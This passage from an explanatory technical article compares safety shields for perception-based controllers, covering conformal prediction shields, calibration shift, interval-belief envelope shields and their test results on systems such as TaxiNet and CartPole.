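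With Δ = 1.2, the heater may aim for any temperature from 31.2 to 38.8 °C. If it takes a reading every five minutes, about 14 of the 288 readings each day may have errors larger than the bound. Some of these errors do no harm, because a heater that aims for 35 °C can tolerate an error of 5 °C. But conformal prediction doesn't limit how large an error can be when it exceeds the bound.

### The conformal shield

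*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to build a shield. A network sorts each image into one of a finite number of states. After calibration, it outputs a set of states instead of a single state, and the set contains the true state with probability at least 1 − α.

1. Before operation, the designer computes a shield for a controller that knows the exact state. It permits an action if, with the best possible choices afterwards, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps is at most λ.
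2. During operation, the calibrated network turns each image into a set of possible states.
3. The conformal shield permits only the actions that the first shield permits for every state in the set.

The last step applies the shared-action rule to a set that is occasionally wrong. As with any intersection of exact-state shields, this can permit an action that leads to a situation like the boat's fork in the river.

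Scarbro and colleagues prove a guarantee for the exact-state shield. If the system starts in a state where the shield permits some action and never gets stuck, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within H steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)^H.

With λ = 0.1, the controller may take a 10% risk at every step, so the upper bound on the probability of a safety violation over 30 steps is 96%. This guarantee is weak even with a perfect sensor, and looking further ahead when computing the shield does not improve the bound.

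The goal for the camera-based controller is to guarantee that each permitted action meets the limit λ with probability at least 1 − α. The proof remains future work because it requires calibration images that match what the controller will see in operation.

They tested the shield on a simulated taxiway, with a small wheeled robot in place of an aircraft. They collected 5,500 images from random positions and used 15% of them for calibration. The network had to identify which of 15 states the robot was in, each combining one of five positions with one of three headings. The robot could be commanded to go straight, left or right, but 10% of the time it carried out one of the other two commands instead. A model checker then calculated the probability that the robot would fail, get stuck or keep going for up to 30 steps.

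Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% or 99.5% made the sets larger, so the robot failed less often but got stuck more often. At 95%, it seldom got stuck and was more likely to complete the run than with an ordinary shield that used the network's single estimate. At the higher levels, it was less likely to complete the run than with the ordinary shield, under which it never got stuck.

### How a controller can invalidate its own calibration

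A 95% bound can hold overall even if the network is nearly always wrong in a particular state, as long as that state is rare in the calibration data. Suppose steam fogs the pool camera whenever the water is above 37 °C. If staff took their 99 images while the heater was set to 35 °C, few or none show a foggy dial. The resulting guard allows heater settings up to 38.8 °C. A controller designed to favor warm water will then keep the pool at a temperature where the camera is unreliable, and far more than 5% of its readings may be outside the bound.

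*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives a severe example of this problem, though with an error in the plant model rather than in a camera. A variable x must not fall below zero. The model predicts that a positive input raises x, but it actually lowers x. The calibration runs use a constant negative input, which raises x, so every run is safe.

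The designer then takes a 90% bound on the model's error in those runs and uses it as the safety margin of a control barrier function. To allow for the margin, the new controller applies a strong positive input that should move x away from zero but instead moves it towards zero. With the paper's settings, the new controller violates the limit with probability 1, and the model's error exceeds the bound in every run.

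One remedy is to recalibrate with data from the new controller and repeat. Scarbro and colleagues suggest this, and *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) describes a similar loop for vehicles whose behaviour changes how others move. But each recalibration changes the controller again, so the newest controller is always calibrated on data from the previous one.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues therefore add an allowance for the change in margin. Suppose the current margin is 3, the latest runs give an error bound of 2, and changing the margin by one unit can change the error by at most 0.2. A new margin of 2 would be too small, because the new controller could produce errors of up to 2.2. A margin of 2.17 is enough, since it covers the measured 2 plus 0.2 times the change of 0.83.

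With this allowance, the chosen probability holds for each new controller, but the designer must know how strongly a change of controller can affect the error. The paper derives a limit on this effect that grows exponentially with the length of the run, so it may be too large to use for long runs. The earlier *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to a car among pedestrians, whose behavior changes with the car's. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes two other approaches, which reweight the calibration examples or adjust the bound during operation.

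Dixit and colleagues avoid the loop by calibrating over every position the robot might visit. Their robot crosses a room full of chairs, and a network draws boxes around them. For each calibration room, they find how much the boxes must grow to cover all the chairs from every sampled position. To cover all the chairs in 85% of new rooms, the boxes must grow by 0.73 m. When they average over positions as well as rooms, the boxes need to grow by only 0.02 m.

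They then tested both margins on a four-legged robot in 30 real room layouts. With the 0.73 m margin, the robot was safe in 90% of trials. With the 0.02 m margin, it hit a chair in half of the trials, and the network's boxes left part of a chair uncovered in every trial.

The robot still got through despite the larger margin. In a room where the bound holds, it holds from every position, so the robot can intersect the boxes it sees from different places, which soon shrinks them. The guarantee also covers the whole trip, whichever route the robot takes. The guarantee requires that the chairs stay still and that the rooms be similar to those used for calibration.

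### Estimating how often the network misreads each state

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, instead estimate how often the network gives each possible reading for each true state. These rates stay the same if a new controller visits some states more often than the old one did. In the pool example, the fog would appear as a high misreading rate at 38 °C, and the shield would allow for it whenever the water might be that warm.

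Each rate is estimated from a limited number of images, so it has a confidence interval. If the network misread 5 out of 100 images of one state in the same way, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. With 50 out of 1,000, it runs from about 3.7% to 6.5%. A system with 16 states and 16 readings has 256 such rates. To be 95% confident that all the intervals are correct, the designer can use a wider interval for each rate, with a confidence level of about 99.98%.

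During operation, the shield tracks a *belief*, which here means a probability for each state rather than just the set of possible states. Because the misreading rates are uncertain, many beliefs fit the same readings, so the shield stores an *envelope* that contains all of them.

Scarbro and Mangal give an example with two states, here called "left" and "right", and a plant that never changes state. Suppose that turning right is safe only in the "left" state. Before the next reading, the probability of "left" is between 0.4 and 0.6. The network's next reading is "left". The probability of this reading is 0.7 to 0.9 when the state is "left" and 0.2 to 0.4 when it is "right".

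By Bayes' rule, if b is the old probability of "left" and w₁ and w₂ are the two reading probabilities, the new probability of "left" is

b × w₁ / (b × w₁ + (1 − b) × w₂).

The lowest possible value uses the smallest b, the smallest w₁ and the largest w₂:

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.28 / 0.52 = 7/13 ≈ 0.54.

The opposite choices give the highest value, 27/31, or about 0.87. The shield permits an action only if, for every belief in the envelope, the probability that the action is safe is at least a threshold β. It therefore permits the right turn at β = 0.5 but not at β = 0.6. A shield that used the middle of each interval would calculate a probability of 0.73 and permit the turn at both thresholds.

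With more states, the exact set of beliefs soon becomes too complicated to store, so the software keeps only the lowest and highest probability for each state. These bounds describe a somewhat larger set. The shield may therefore block an action that the exact calculation would allow, but never the reverse.

If every calibration image shows a dry taxiway in daylight, the intervals may be wrong at night or in the rain. The model also assumes that misreadings are independent given the true state, so a shadow that causes the same misreading ten times in a row would make the shield assign more and more probability to the wrong state.

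### From one step to a whole run

The threshold β applies to a single action. Let γ be the lowest probability that an action the exact-state shield permits will keep the plant in a chosen set of safe states for one more step. Each step then preserves safety with a probability of at least βγ, and a run of H steps is safe with a probability of at least

(βγ)^H.

This holds if the true misreading rates are inside their intervals. Scarbro and Mangal assume that the designer knows how the plant behaves and can calculate γ. When the plant's behaviour is unknown, methods like the one in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) can estimate a suitable set of states from recorded data.

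Even when γ = 1, the bound falls quickly. For 20 steps, it is about 0.36 with β = 0.95, 0.12 with β = 0.90 and 0.04 with β = 0.85. To guarantee that 95% of 20-step runs are safe, β would have to be about 0.997. For a heater that acts 288 times a day, even β = 0.999 guarantees only about a 75% chance of a safe day.

In practice, runs usually avoid failure more often than the bound guarantees, because many permitted actions are much safer than the threshold requires. In a taxiing test with β = 0.95, 66% of runs avoided failure, while the bound guaranteed only 36%. Calibrating on complete runs or rooms, as in the chair experiment, avoids compounding the risk over the steps. But each run or room then counts as one calibration example, so the data take much longer to collect.

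### Testing the shields on four systems

Scarbro and Mangal compared five shields on four simulated systems.

| System | States | Possible readings | Steps per run | A run fails if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 16 | 16 | 20 | The aircraft strays or turns too far from the centre line |
| Obstacle | 50 | 3 | 25 | A robot on a grid hits an obstacle |
| CartPole | 82 | 82 | 15 | A cart moves too far or the pole on it tips too far |
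| Refuel | 344 | 29 | 30 | A robot hits an obstacle or runs out of fuel |

The misreading rates for TaxiNet came from a real taxiing network, and those for CartPole came from a network trained for the test. The rates for Obstacle and Refuel were invented.

The comparison included the envelope shield and four others. One tracked a single belief based on the estimated rates, another tracked a sample of up to 500 beliefs, and a third used only the latest reading. The fourth, the support-based shield of Carr and colleagues, depends only on which states are possible.

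In every test, a neural network trained without a shield proposed the actions. If the shield blocked an action, the system took a random permitted one instead. If the shield permitted no action, the run ended and counted as stuck. Each result comes from 200 runs. Under "uniform perception", the simulator drew new misreading rates for each run from within the intervals. Under "adversarial perception", it used fixed rates chosen to cause many failures.

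The following results are for uniform perception. Each shield with a threshold used the value that gave it the fewest failures.

| Shield | TaxiNet: failed | TaxiNet: stuck | Obstacle: failed | Obstacle: stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 25.5% | 21.5% | 5.5% | 80.5% |
| Sampled beliefs | 26.5% | 26.5% | 8.5% | 86% |
| Single belief | 35.5% | 15.5% | 16% | 52.5% |
| Latest reading only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 1% | 99% |
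| Support-based | 9% | 91% | 1% | 99% |

Worst-case bounds are of little use for such a network. The support-based shield, for example, treats a state with a probability of 0.01% the same as one with a probability of 49%. On TaxiNet it found no winning region, so it blocked almost every run at the start.

The envelope had fewer failures than the single belief on both systems but got stuck more often. Under adversarial perception, it failed in 27% of TaxiNet runs, compared with 37.5% for the single belief.

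The size of this advantage is uncertain. With 200 runs, the 95% intervals for the two TaxiNet failure rates under uniform perception overlap (20–32% and 29–43%). The gap almost disappeared in a separate set of adversarial TaxiNet tests with different interval widths. At their best settings, the envelope failed in 27% of runs and the single belief in 29.5%, but the envelope got stuck in 19.5% and the single belief in 0.5%.

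Scarbro and Mangal also tested the conformal shield on TaxiNet, using the simulated taxiway images from the 2025 study. At the settings with the fewest failures, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%. The envelope failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%.

The conformal shield failed in only 25 of its 200 runs, mostly because 171 others got stuck and ended before they could fail. Only 4 runs reached the end. At a confidence level of 95%, the shield never got stuck, but it failed in 75% of runs.

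Part of the difference arises because the conformal shield uses only the latest image, while the envelope uses all past readings. The test also assumed that the calibration data matched the images in operation, so it did not examine the conformal shield's main weakness, which is a mismatch between the two.

### What getting stuck costs

In these tests a stuck run ends, but a real machine still has to do something. Scarbro and colleagues suggest taking another reading, going straight, stopping or alerting a person. An aircraft on a taxiway can usually brake and wait, so getting stuck delays it. An aircraft in flight can't stop and wait, and for the incubator both heating and switching off can be unsafe. For machines like these, the designer should count a stuck run as a failure unless a fallback controller can take over safely.

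The designer also has to weigh stops against crashes. At β = 0.90, the single-belief shield failed in 36% of the main TaxiNet runs and got stuck in only 1%. The envelope failed in 25.5% and got stuck in 21.5%, so it is better if a crash is more than about twice as bad as a stop. But if a crash is more than about three times as bad, as it certainly is for a real aircraft, never starting is better than using the envelope, even though it counts as getting stuck every time. No shield in this test makes the network good enough to taxi with, so the designer needs a better sensor.

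### When a simpler shield does as well

If a single reading nearly identifies the state, tracking beliefs adds little. On CartPole, the single-belief, latest-reading and support-based shields each failed in 1.5% of runs and never got stuck. The sampled-belief shield failed in 0.5%, but with 200 runs that difference is too small to matter. The envelope was too slow to test there.

Refuel was also too large for the envelope, and its readings don't show how close the robot is to a crash or an empty tank. The single-belief shield could avoid all failures, but only by getting stuck in 84% of runs. The latest-reading shield with β = 0.5 never got stuck and failed in 3% of runs. The simplest shield is the best choice here if a failure only means restarting a cheap robot, but a 3% failure rate over 30 steps is far too high if a failure could injure someone.

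The simpler shields also need less computing time. On TaxiNet, one decision took 9.4 microseconds on average with a single belief, 21 milliseconds with sampled beliefs and 83 milliseconds with the envelope. An aircraft that corrects its steering once a second could use any of them, but a controller that acts 250 times a second, like the Segway's, has only 4 milliseconds for each decision.
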